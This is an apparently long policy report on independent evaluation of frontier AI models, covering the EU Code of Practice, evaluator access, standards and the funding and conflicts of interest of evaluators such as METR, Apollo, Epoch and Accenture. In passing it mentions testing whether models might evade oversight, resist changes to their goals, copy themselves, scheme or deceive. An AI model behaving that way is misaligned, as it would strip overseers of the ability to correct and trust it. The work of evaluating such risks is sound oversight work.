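The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the Code, and they started work in September 2024. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, small businesses, academics, AI safety experts and civil society organisations, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of the 13 appointed experts led work on the safety and security chapter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

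Campaigners could comment on the drafts, but the experts decided what went into them, so research was another way to influence the text. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, January 2025) considered how governments, companies and third parties should divide the work of developing tests. It identified a conflict of interest when companies assess their own models, and recommended accreditation and clear guidelines to help outside evaluators. One co-author, Anka Reuel, was a vice-chair for the Code's safety chapter, so at least one drafter knew the arguments well, though this doesn't prove that the paper changed the Code.

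The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports that the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the Commission's AI Office and suitable third parties. In the final drafting round, a think tank called interface asked for third-party assessment by default, with a developer exempt only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

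The final text makes outside evaluation the default, and its example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days, or four working weeks. This closely resembles interface's proposal, but the drafters may have got the figure from someone else. The final text also has a second exemption, so interface didn't get everything it wanted.

### The dispute over companies' access

In April 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, claimed in a report that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the Code. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, gives their main evidence. Model developers, including 15 US-based companies, had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. In other workshops, civil society groups, publishers and small businesses were mostly limited to voting with emojis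 for questions and comments on an online platform.

The Commission denied any structural favouring. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that everyone could contribute on equal terms and by the same routes, Kroet reports. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of the third draft, which offered dedicated workshops to developers and to representatives of EU governments. The announcement, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also mentions plans to invite civil society organisations to additional workshops.

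Shortly before the Code's publication, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had private meetings and were the only ones to see the latest version. Separate meetings with developers can be reasonable, since they know how they train and test their models and would have to follow the Code. Seeing the text early would be a more serious advantage, because other participants could not respond to late changes. The evidence that companies weakened the Code on outside evaluation is mixed, because the final text kept the requirement, with exemptions but also with detailed terms on access.

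The campaigners also objected to the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes their complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The campaigners argued that Wavestone, which had won a Microsoft partnership award, and Intellera, part of the Accenture group, had a commercial interest in the rules. Accenture has since become one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, so the same corporate group has worked on both the rules and the assessments.

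### What the Code asks of developers

The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The drafters assumed that the chapter would affect 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

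Developers who sign must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer's own team must test the model for each risk, and so must qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions.

The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any other change that would make it materially riskier. This is sensible for a cheaper version of an existing model. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and the reference model may never have had an outside evaluation. A model on the market before July 2025, when the Commission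 published the Code, can qualify as the reference model if the developer knows it well and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The second exception applies when a developer searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Without this exception, a shortage of evaluators could block a release. However, a developer could exploit the exception by offering poor terms and then reporting that nobody suitable had accepted. It would still have to justify the absence of an evaluator to the AI Office.

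Evaluators should get adequate resources, which the chapter describes in some detail:

- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- relevant information about training data and earlier test results;
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most risks and methods;
- adequate computing power, staff and engineering support.

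Twenty business days is far longer than the few days OpenAI reportedly gave testers in April 2025. The chapter also bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' test runs without permission, which addresses the worry that test questions will end up in training data.

Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to models already on the market. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for their tests or publications, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. A developer can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless the circumstances are exceptional. This is a limited version of the safe harbour that researchers have asked for, because it covers evaluators whom the developer has selected. A researcher who tests a chatbot without an invitation may get no protection.

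The timing of assessments leaves a larger gap. The chapter requires a full assessment, including outside evaluation, at least before a model goes on the market, but lighter tests by the company can be enough during development. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before any outsider had to examine it. This problem led METR to ask for access inside companies.

The public won't necessarily see the results either. Developers must send the AI Office their full report, redacted only where national security law requires it, along with any available reports from outside evaluators that confidentiality agreements allow them to share. They publish only a summary, and only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. The AI Office can see far more than readers of a system card, but it needs staff who can interpret the evidence.

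### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list. Developers that don't sign must still obey the AI Act but can show compliance in other ways. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

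Mistral signed the Code, although by June 2026 it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The Code requires a framework from any signatory whose models carry systemic risk, but the company may not have to publish it. If this requirement applies to Mistral, the AI Office may therefore have a document that METR and the Future of Life Institute can't check.

Campaigners can use the Code against companies that never signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the evaluator clause with the testing practices of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies. The comparison has no legal force, but a standard that competitors have accepted is harder to dismiss than one invented by a campaign group.

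### METR's contract with the AI Office

METR has a paid contract to give the AI Office technical assistance with its approach and methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR says the contract provides a small part of its income. Loss of control is one of the four risks in the Code, so the AI Office will have to judge developers' claims about whether a model might evade oversight, resist changes to its goals or copy itself. METR has tested for such abilities since 2023.

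The AI Office had trouble building this expertise itself. In their July 2025 statement, the drafters praised its staff but called for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They said urgent deadlines left nobody with the job of following frontier AI developments and working out their implications for the office. They recommended copying the UK AI Security Institute, which had used a specialised recruitment team and salaries unusually high for government to hire experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

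Until the AI Office has enough specialists, a contract with METR is a quick way to get advice. Contractors can help the office design methods and ask developers better questions, but the office also needs staff who can tell when the contractors are wrong. METR works with many of the companies the office supervises, which gives METR useful experience but makes independent judgement within the office more important.

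### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed document that explains how to do something, such as test a product or manage a risk. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, develop most European standards, and their joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. The Commission can ask the associations for standards to support a law. If it accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers, so its wording can matter almost as much as the law itself.

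The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, which send experts to working groups, comment on drafts and vote on the final text. The committee doesn't pay most experts, so their employers have to cover their time. A large technology company can assign staff in several countries to a standard for years, while a non-profit with 30 employees would have to take a researcher away from its main work. European groups representing consumers, workers and the environment can take part in the discussions, but unlike the national bodies, they don't have a vote.

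That makes it easy for companies to outnumber civil society without breaking any rule. Companies have relevant knowledge, and a standard that engineers can't apply is useless. But companies also have an interest in requirements that match what they already do. The Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability when developing AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

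The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by contrast, is a government agency whose staff write and publish draft guidance, then invite comments from anyone. In 2026 it released one such draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated tests of language models. A small group can contribute with a single well-argued letter, as METR has done several times, and doesn't need a seat on a committee. However, the agency decides which comments to accept, and its guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

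### Standards that evaluators write themselves

Evaluators can also publish a standard without waiting for an official body. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, did this with AEF-1, which covers the conditions for independent assessments. In 2025, researchers from METR, SecureBio and other organisations published STREAM, which covers how developers report tests for dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemical and biological risks. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

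Under STREAM, a developer's report should explain which threat a test addresses, how the test works and how it is scored. It should also describe the elicitation, give the model's results, compare them with a human or other baseline, and explain how they affected the developer's conclusion about risk. To interpret a score of 60% on a biology test, for example, readers need to know whether experts score 30% or 90%, whether the developer had switched off the model's refusals, and what score would have changed its decision.

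STREAM is voluntary, and a developer can follow it fully while reporting a weak test, although doing so makes the weakness easier to see. The Code asks for similar information in a report for the AI Office, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. STREAM is for the reports that developers publish, so it could help readers who have no legal right to the full evidence.

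METR has also used the Code to write a template for companies. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, along with METR's comparison of existing company policies and California's SB 53. A company without the staff to write a policy from scratch could adapt it, which could spread METR's choices without a committee vote.

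### What government institutes take from evaluators

Government institutes have begun to publish their own guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later concentrated on the science of evaluation. The UK is coordinating the network's work in 2026.

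The members agree that evaluators should state their objective before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and check the quality of their results. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions they haven't settled, such as how much evaluators should disclose about concerning capabilities and how flexible reporting templates should be.

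*Best Practice* is a 2026 guide for third-party evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. One of its main warnings is against tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score, since this can make a model look better than it is. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70% to 80% of the questions, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the final test. METR follows the same principle by separating development tasks from test tasks.

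The guide leaves out most of the harder work, including tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how models tend to behave, and experiments on whether AI helps people cause harm. It refers readers to other documents for agents, including METR's example protocol. It also cites a paper on reading evaluation logs whose co-authors include Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn and Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt. Governments still rely heavily on outside evaluators' methods for the tests that matter most for loss of control.

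In Canada's contribution, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the industry department ISED asks evaluators to disclose their purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. It gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may not be better.

The Canadian guidance would keep some material from the public, including dangerous biological data, methods for defeating safeguards and many test questions. It suggests sharing sensitive findings with trusted parties, such as developers and government institutes, and says that impartial third parties, including the institutes, are well suited to holding hidden test sets. This could lead governments to compete with non-profits. If developers and evaluators send their most sensitive evidence only to government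 institutes, METR and SecureBio may have less evidence to use, and the public will depend more on what governments choose to publish.

Government institutes and non-profits also recruit from the same small group of specialists. Non-profits can't match the access to classified knowledge that a government institute can offer, but they can publish results that embarrass a minister as well as a company. For now the two mostly build on each other's work. METR, for example, runs its tests on the British institute's software.

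## Who pays for evaluation

Evaluators have to pay contractors, find computing power and compete with AI companies for a small number of specialists. Donors, developers and governments can supply the money. Any of these funders can influence an evaluator without asking for a particular result, because an evaluator who hopes for another grant or contract can usually guess which findings would be unwelcome.

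### Donations to METR

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, the non-profit behind TED talks. The initiative's backers include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a project by METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR.

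A year later, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could use about $5 million in 2026. Donors offered far more. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious money. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the total isn't METR's annual budget.

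Money may no longer be METR's main constraint. METR said in *FYI*, an earlier appeal to donors, that fundraising limited its recruitment because AI companies were offering researchers such high pay. By autumn 2026, METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to an interview with Beth Barnes that Business Standard cites.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its rule on donations from their employees has become stricter. The earlier appeal said METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was generous, since an evaluator that got 45% of its income from staff at the companies it assessed would have found it hard to do without their support. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction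 of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through funds that donate on their advice.

METR names many of its donors but doesn't list how much each one gave, so outsiders can't work out how much METR would lose if a particular donor left. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding among the subjects it sorts by confidentiality.

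Donors also influence what an evaluator studies. Those who fear losing control of AI will pay for tests of that risk, and may be less interested in whether a model treats job applicants fairly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns of both "industry and ideological capture" in this field. Refusing company money protects METR against industry capture but does little to prevent ideological capture.

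### Free use of models

METR accepts free use of AI companies' models for its evaluations, research and engineering, and describes the amount as significant. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, the units of text by which developers usually measure and charge for use.

METR's earlier appeal gave an example of a conflicting incentive. Several companies were letting METR use their models for research even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. If one withdrew the offer, METR would have to pay for access or work more slowly.

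Free tokens for testing the developer's own model are easy to defend, because METR would otherwise have to buy a product to criticise it. Free tokens for METR's own engineering are closer to a gift. METR has raised $71 million, so it could probably afford to pay for some of that use, or at least publish what it would have cost.

### Fees from developers

Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends this as a way to build an evaluation industry like larger, established ones, at least until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms. An evaluator that charges for its work doesn't have to persuade donors to subsidise companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

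Apollo has four rules to limit the resulting conflict of interest. It won't accept a fee that depends on an evaluation's outcome, or work that would misrepresent its results. It won't take grants or investments from an organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate, apart from payment under the evaluation contract. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on that company's evaluation.

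These are good rules, but they don't remove the incentive to win the next contract. A developer can pay the full fee for a damning report and then hire a different evaluator next time. The risk is greater when there are few possible customers, and only a handful of companies build frontier models.

Commercial evaluation businesses can grow quickly. LMArena, which ranks models by asking users to compare their answers, raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). It sells evaluation services to AI companies and works with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Within four months after LMArena launched its first commercial product, customers were using its services at a rate worth more than $30 million a year. LMArena says its method is transparent and open-source, which lets outsiders check some of its work. But it has an interest in staying on good terms with the developers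 whose models it publicly ranks.

### Money from governments

Governments pay for evaluation through both contracts and grants. METR works for the European AI Office under a paid contract, while the UK AI Security Institute appears on METR's list of donors. Thurnherr and colleagues also distinguish work by government contractors from work by third parties with grants. A contract usually gives the government more say over the task than a grant does. An evaluator with a grant is freer to choose its own questions, but it still has to hope the grant will be renewed.

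A government doesn't sell the model, so it has less reason than the developer to want a good score. It may still want evidence that supports its policy, and its priorities can change at an election. METR can tolerate that risk because the European contract provides only a small part of its income. A group that depended on one ministry for its funding would be much more exposed.

### What the system cards reveal about funders

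Outside evaluators produce a minority of the tests that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, traced all 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations responsible for them and then to those organisations' funders. Of these evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per system card.

The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Their funding came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce among so few evaluators and funders.

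The field depends on a small number of funders, who could do it a lot of damage by withdrawing their support at the same time. The same names may recur simply because few philanthropists care about testing frontier AI, and the overlap doesn't show that a funder changed any result.

The study can include only relationships that evaluators and funders disclose, so a confidential contract wouldn't appear in it. A simple count also gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a long investigation. System cards leave out tests that the developer doesn't cite, probably including METR's assessments of DeepSeek's models. The 68% therefore covers only the testing that developers report.

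### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over developer funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the problems to be developed, but its contract with Epoch kept this secret until about the time OpenAI announced o3 that December. OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Outsiders then learned about the funding and that OpenAI had seen most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either.

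Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted on LessWrong in January 2025 that Epoch had been wrong not to be more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. In defence of the benchmark, he said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and had supported Epoch's plan to hold some back so that it could check scores independently.

When Epoch tested the released version of the model in April 2025, o3 solved about 10% of the problems. The gap between this result and OpenAI's own score isn't evidence of cheating, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch's set of problems had changed. But a verbal promise couldn't reassure people who already doubted OpenAI's score.

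Commissioning hundreds of research-level problems is expensive, and FrontierMath might have been much smaller without a rich sponsor. Epoch's greater mistake was to keep OpenAI's sponsorship secret while giving OpenAI the answers. If Epoch had disclosed both at the start, mathematicians could have considered them before deciding whether to take part, and readers could have treated OpenAI's score with more caution.

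The collaborations listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* now include OpenAI's payments for FrontierMath, a 2026 audit of the benchmark's data, model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic. Epoch promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with the industry, and says it seeks full editorial independence over what it publishes. It charges at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients.

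Epoch also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks. It argues that the gains would give it more to spend in a future where its work matters most. Epoch is open about this, but the investments give it a financial interest in how investors see the AI progress it measures.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic raises a harder problem than a one-off sponsorship, because the two companies also do business together. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The companies formed a joint business group in December 2025, according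 to Tom's Guide.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

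Accenture meets the condition on ownership, and there is no sign that Anthropic's payments depend on the results. Accenture seems unlikely to be able to meet the condition on other business.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now to evaluate its models, because the work is urgent and no system of pooled or government funding exists. It would prefer such funding and accepts that it shouldn't pay its own evaluator in the long term. METR, which also works inside Anthropic, uses its own funds. Anthropic says that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help with the evaluations, and that Anthropic remains responsible for the models' safety. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the deal isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

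Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is probably a greater source of pressure than the evaluation fee. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of nearly $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. But Accenture also helps clients use AI, including Anthropic's, and a report that Claude was unsafe could make them hesitate. Separate management for the evaluators might reduce this conflict, but the open letter's signatories are right that a company without the joint business wouldn't have it.

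The Straits Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Accenture's deal could contribute to that problem if the firm became the evaluator for several developers, because the industry would then depend on one firm's judgement and commercial ties.

### Which of OpenAI's assessors receive payment

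OpenAI's four assessors don't all have the same funding policy. METR takes no funding from AI companies, so OpenAI isn't paying it for its part in the November 2026 programme. Apollo generally asks for a market fee, so OpenAI is probably paying for Apollo's four-month study, though it could be an exception.

It is less clear whether OpenAI paid Transluce and Goodfire. A payment to Goodfire wouldn't be surprising, since Goodfire is a company and its work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce is a non-profit, but non-profits can also charge for their work. Each assessor should state in its report whether OpenAI paid it and on what terms, just as METR disclosed that its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid.

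### Donors who own part of Anthropic

Critics of METR argue that Anthropic's money can reach an evaluator indirectly, through Anthropic's investors. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times. That doesn't fully answer the criticism, because it doesn't rule out money from the companies' investors.

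Some of METR's donors have ties to investors in Anthropic. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first funding round. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also took part. METR's list of donors includes Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and "individuals from Jane Street", a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. METR also lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Tallinn.

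Epoch AI publishes the dates and amounts of donations, which makes its funding easier to judge. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Epoch lists grants from Coefficient Giving totalling about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That is roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another $1.2 million.

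Epoch would struggle to replace a donor of that size, whatever the donor owned. A donor with shares in Anthropic could also lose money if an evaluator published something damaging about the company, or gain if the evaluator criticised a competitor. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, for instance, embarrassed Anthropic's main rival.

Moskovitz has tried to reduce the conflict by moving a large holding of Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle, so gains on those shares should go to charity and not to him. But a higher Anthropic share price could still mean a bigger budget for grants. Some of these donors have also worried about dangerous AI for years and may well want evaluators to be strict with every company, including one they helped to start.

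METR has called Anthropic's main evidence on automated research inadequate and said that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold. An evaluator protecting its donors' investments would be unlikely to make those criticisms, which supports METR's side of the argument. Investors have an opportunity to influence evaluators, but the records contain no evidence that any of them has used it. METR could answer more of the criticism by publishing the amounts of its donations, as Epoch does.

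The issue may become more important as Anthropic's staff give money away. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. METR's current rule bars gifts from them while they work at Anthropic. It isn't clear how the rule would apply to a foundation they had funded but other people controlled, or to a founder who had left.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

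The best evidence on whether payment changes an auditor's findings comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a state that required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

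The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they no longer depended on the factory for payment;
- other engineers returned to some of the factories to repeat the measurements;
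- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer rely on false reports to hide it from the regulator.

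The new rules were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. An auditor with a guaranteed fee might still cut corners if nobody checked the readings. This matters for AI because most proposals focus more on who pays than on repeating the evaluator's work to check it.

The result applies most directly to laws that let developers choose their auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes a clause of Illinois' SB 315 under which a large developer hires its own auditor every year, much as the Gujarat factories did under the old system. California's SB 813 also lets the assessed company pay, and a company that dislikes one assessor's findings can go to another.

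The remedy is harder to apply to AI evaluation than to pollution control. Engineers can repeat a pollution reading with standard equipment and compare it with a legal limit. There is no such limit for a model's tendency to deceive, and two competent evaluators may disagree because they used different prompts. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do much the same job. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of specialised AI evaluators, and random assignment could assign biologists to test a model for scheming. A fund could still assign evaluators at random within a speciality once there were enough of them.

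Repeat checks would be easier to adopt. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on the same saved version of a model and read some of the same transcripts. The first team would know that someone might find its mistakes, and readers would learn how much the result depended on who ran the tests.

### Pooled funds, levies and public institutes

With a pooled fund, the industry would still pay for evaluation, but developers would not hire their own evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on the spending figures in the paper, this was about $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and philanthropists could also contribute.

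Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a limited AAL-1 audit at up to $600,000, so the lower figure of $10 million from one company could pay for 16 of them, or for a few audits at the higher levels.

Koivula and Tlaie cite the American energy company Enron as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees and failed to act on signs of fraud. To avoid this, they want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. Koivula was then a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI, but their plan would give neither group control of the fund.

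The plan would start with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, bringing its founding members together and supplying the first money. This is practical because the Forum already has an AI Safety Fund, but it gives the companies a strong position at the start. No single developer could punish an evaluator for work it disliked, but the companies could still do so together by reducing their contributions.

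A compulsory levy would prevent AI companies from withdrawing an evaluator's funding after a bad report. American national banks already pay compulsory fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which employs the examiners who supervise them. Congress would have to pass a law to create an AI levy and decide which companies pay and who spends the money.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for public funding of AI evaluation in general because it is scientific infrastructure, like the work of national measurement laboratories. Public institutes would create and maintain tests, publish their methods and pay enough to attract experts. The law would protect them from the companies whose systems they test. It would also have to protect them from ministers, since the US government changed its own institute's mission in 2025.

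| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's donations | Philanthropists and other donors | METR and the developer have to agree | Donors' interests, and dependence on access |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The developer, in practice | The developer | The auditor wants next year's contract |
| AI Assessment Fund | AI companies jointly, with some philanthropy | The fund | Companies can reduce a voluntary contribution |
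| Compulsory levy | AI companies, by law | A public body or independent fund | Needs legislation and good management |
| Public institute | Taxpayers | The institute does the work itself | A new government can change its priorities |

Anthropic, one of the largest developers, has said since June 2026 that it wants pooled or government funding for evaluation. It could pay into an independent fund now, without waiting for Congress, and let the fund choose whether to hire Accenture. METR would have to decide whether its refusal of company money extends to a fund that companies pay into.

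Neutral funding would still leave developers in control of access. If a fund chose a strict evaluator and the developer could refuse it access, the fund would have to send one the developer preferred. In Gujarat, the state required the audits, so a factory couldn't simply turn away its assigned auditor.

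## Personal ties, future access and conflict-of-interest rules

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still have reasons to judge it leniently. The evaluator's researchers may be former employees of the developer, own shares in it or hope to work there. Some may have a spouse or close friend on the staff. Many share the developer's beliefs about what AI will become, and the evaluator usually wants the developer to give it access again.

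Bias from an evaluator's personal ties to a company is hard to detect in a finished report because the evaluator rarely needs to write anything false. It can choose an easier question, accept a redaction it might otherwise have contested, or call a serious weakness minor. Bias can also make a report too harsh, for instance when a researcher left the company on bad terms.

| Tie | How it could bias a report | What could reveal the bias |
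|---|---|---|
| Former employment | The researcher trusts old colleagues' explanations too easily, or resents them | Dated work histories, with a note of who wrote which part |
| Shares | A harsh finding could cost the researcher money, and one about a rival could earn it | A list of holdings, including shares in competitors |
| Family and friends | The researcher avoids a finding that would hurt someone close | Disclosure to someone outside the team who can remove people from it |
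| Job offers | The researcher avoids annoying a future employer | The date when talks began, and a record of where evaluators work next |
| Shared beliefs | The team looks for dangers it already expects and reads unclear results as confirmation | Reanalysis by people who start from different views |
| Hope of being invited back | The evaluator drops criticisms it can't fully prove | Earlier drafts, the company's requests for changes, and work by evaluators that don't need its permission |

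### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is the field's main attempt to set conflict-of-interest rules. METR applied it in its Frontier Risk Report, Transluce in an evaluation of how models handle mental health, and SecureBio in its general principles. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

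The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes the standard's clauses on control and disclosure in his critical reading, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake in it held by a competitor of the developer. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as someone on the evaluation also working for the developer or a direct competitor.

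The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more to say about access and publication. This is the open letter that more than 100 researchers signed on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. It asks companies to give embedded evaluators:

- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff;
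- full editorial control, with redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety;
- direct communication with the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report.

The letter also asks each company to admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree. It cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms it proposes, but says the field needs far more work to make embedded evaluation effective.

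These rules can clash with an evaluator's contract. SecureBio says that developers have no authority to redact its results to conceal unfavourable findings, and that it will indicate whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. But SecureBio works in Anthropic's lowest tier, where evaluators need the company's permission to publish at all, so Anthropic could conceal unfavourable findings by withholding the whole report.

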